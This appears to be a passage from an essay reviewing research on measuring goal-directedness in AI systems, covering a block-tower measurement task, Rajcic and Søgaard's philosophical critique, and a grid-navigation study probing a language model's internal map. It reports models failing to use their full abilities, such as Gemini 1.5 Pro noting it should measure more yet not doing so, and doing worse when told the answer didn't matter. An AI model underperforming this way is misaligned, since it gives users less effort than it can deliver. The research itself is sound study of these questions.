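One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The model couldn't see the blocks' heights. It could only take measurements, which were off by about 10 per cent, and it had the information that repeating them would help. In a separate test, the model only estimated the height of one block, which showed how accurate it could be. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, a model with this accuracy should manage 17, and its towers average 16.5. It has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres, so its score is 0.75. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 if its towers were as tall as those skills allowed.

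Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, didn't fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks. Telling one of them to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

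These results don't settle whether language models really have goals, because Everitt and colleagues took the goal from their own instructions. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing something else, such as a short answer, and they point out that its training may have encouraged this. The formula also works only for things that can do better than chance. For a rock, the actual result, the random result and the best result are all the same, so its score is zero divided by zero.

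### A stone that craves cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind is objective. Two of their examples modify the case of the mouse in the corridor. In one, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so nobody could distinguish a stone that is trying to get the cheese from one that isn't. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it runs, so a mouse trying to reach the black hole would look the same as one running at random.

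Rajcic and Søgaard allow that MacDermott and colleagues' proof may already deal with the stone. It seems to deal with the black hole as well. If both moves lead to the same result, the assumed goal gives each a probability of one half, which is no better than a blind guess, so the mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that any move would score 0, which makes 0 the highest possible score too. But that is a problem only if the score is taken to measure wanting. As a measure of evidence, 0 is correct, because nobody could learn from the mouse's movements whether it wanted the black hole.

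Their better arguments concern which goal to attribute. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not take the cheese now if it could only eat it tomorrow. Every description of a goal can be made more detailed, and the mouse's behaviour in one corridor fits many such descriptions. Competition adds another difficulty, because what each of two mice should do depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that runs away from the cheese might be bluffing. The calculations soon become too long to carry out, and the measure of a single mouse assumes that this problem doesn't arise.

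Looking inside a system doesn't remove every difficulty either, because different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different mechanisms. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it represents cheese as such. Rajcic and Søgaard also report an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. They then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the task wasn't encoded in a form their program could read. The numbers fully determine how a network sorts things, so anyone could find out which task it had learned by giving it some examples.

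They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a model, not a property of the system alone. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that goals exist only in the observer. The speed of a train is also relative, because a passenger on board and a person on the platform will give different figures, but they have to agree on the speed once they agree on what to measure it against. It would be Jaynes's fallacy to say that the train has one speed regardless of any comparison, but not to say that it is doing 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform.

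Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer researchers to put many agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first deciding what their goals are. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms but respond by combining behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate grids with walls to reach a goal square. The model did worse when grids were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

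The researchers then trained a small program to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstructed maps were rough. They identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and usually put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. When the model made a move that was wrong on the real grid, the move was right on the reconstructed map about 58 per cent of the time. Some of those matches must be coincidences, because there are only four possible moves. But the result suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Comparing the moves with the real grid alone could not have shown this.

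It is less certain that the model uses the map to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer, at the points in the text where they had read the map, the model moved as before. Its moves changed only when they altered all the layers together at certain other points. A program may be able to read a map from activity that the model doesn't use in that form.

In one of their experiments, they put a useless key on some grids that had no door. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. When there were two equally short routes and the key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. The description "It wants to reach the goal square" had fitted the model's behaviour well on the ordinary grids, but it left out this attraction to keys. An experimenter could similarly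 offer a mouse yellow plastic to find out whether it is after cheese or anything yellow. Each such test rules out some descriptions of the goal, but only ones that somebody has thought to test.
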